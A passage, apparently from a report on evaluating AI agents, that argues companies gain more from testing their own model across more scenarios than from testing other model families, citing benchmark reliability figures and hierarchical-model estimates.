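Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter to a company that has already chosen its model. If it uses the family 2 model and is deciding whether to adopt policy B, it needs good evidence about that model in its own kinds of scenario. Testing more scenarios would help, but testing other families would cost money without directly answering the question.

Hardy and colleagues' results support this view. They examined how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks would rank complete systems (a model with a particular harness) and the underlying models across harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems but only 0.148 to 0.841 for underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability for underlying models by at most 0.097, because most benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. These benchmarks are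 already good enough for choosing between complete systems, but adding tasks would not make them a good basis for claims about the underlying models.

Other families matter when a company has little evidence about its own model. A company using the family 3 model estimated a difference of 0 points between the policies, with an interval from −28 to +28. The hierarchical model can also use results from the other two families, but how much they change the estimate depends on how similar the families are. The best estimate for family 3 moves from 0 to −18 points if the families' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only to −4 if the standard deviation is 20. Because so little is known about that standard deviation, running another 30 scenarios on the company's own model would be more useful than arguing about the right value.

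With the narrow approach, the company also has to decide whether its old result still applies when the provider replaces the model with one it hasn't tested. A new version may behave similarly, but the 5.3-point range among the Mistral models shows that models in the same family can differ. If the company has saved its scenarios and harness, it can rerun both policies on the new version instead of relying on a general claim.
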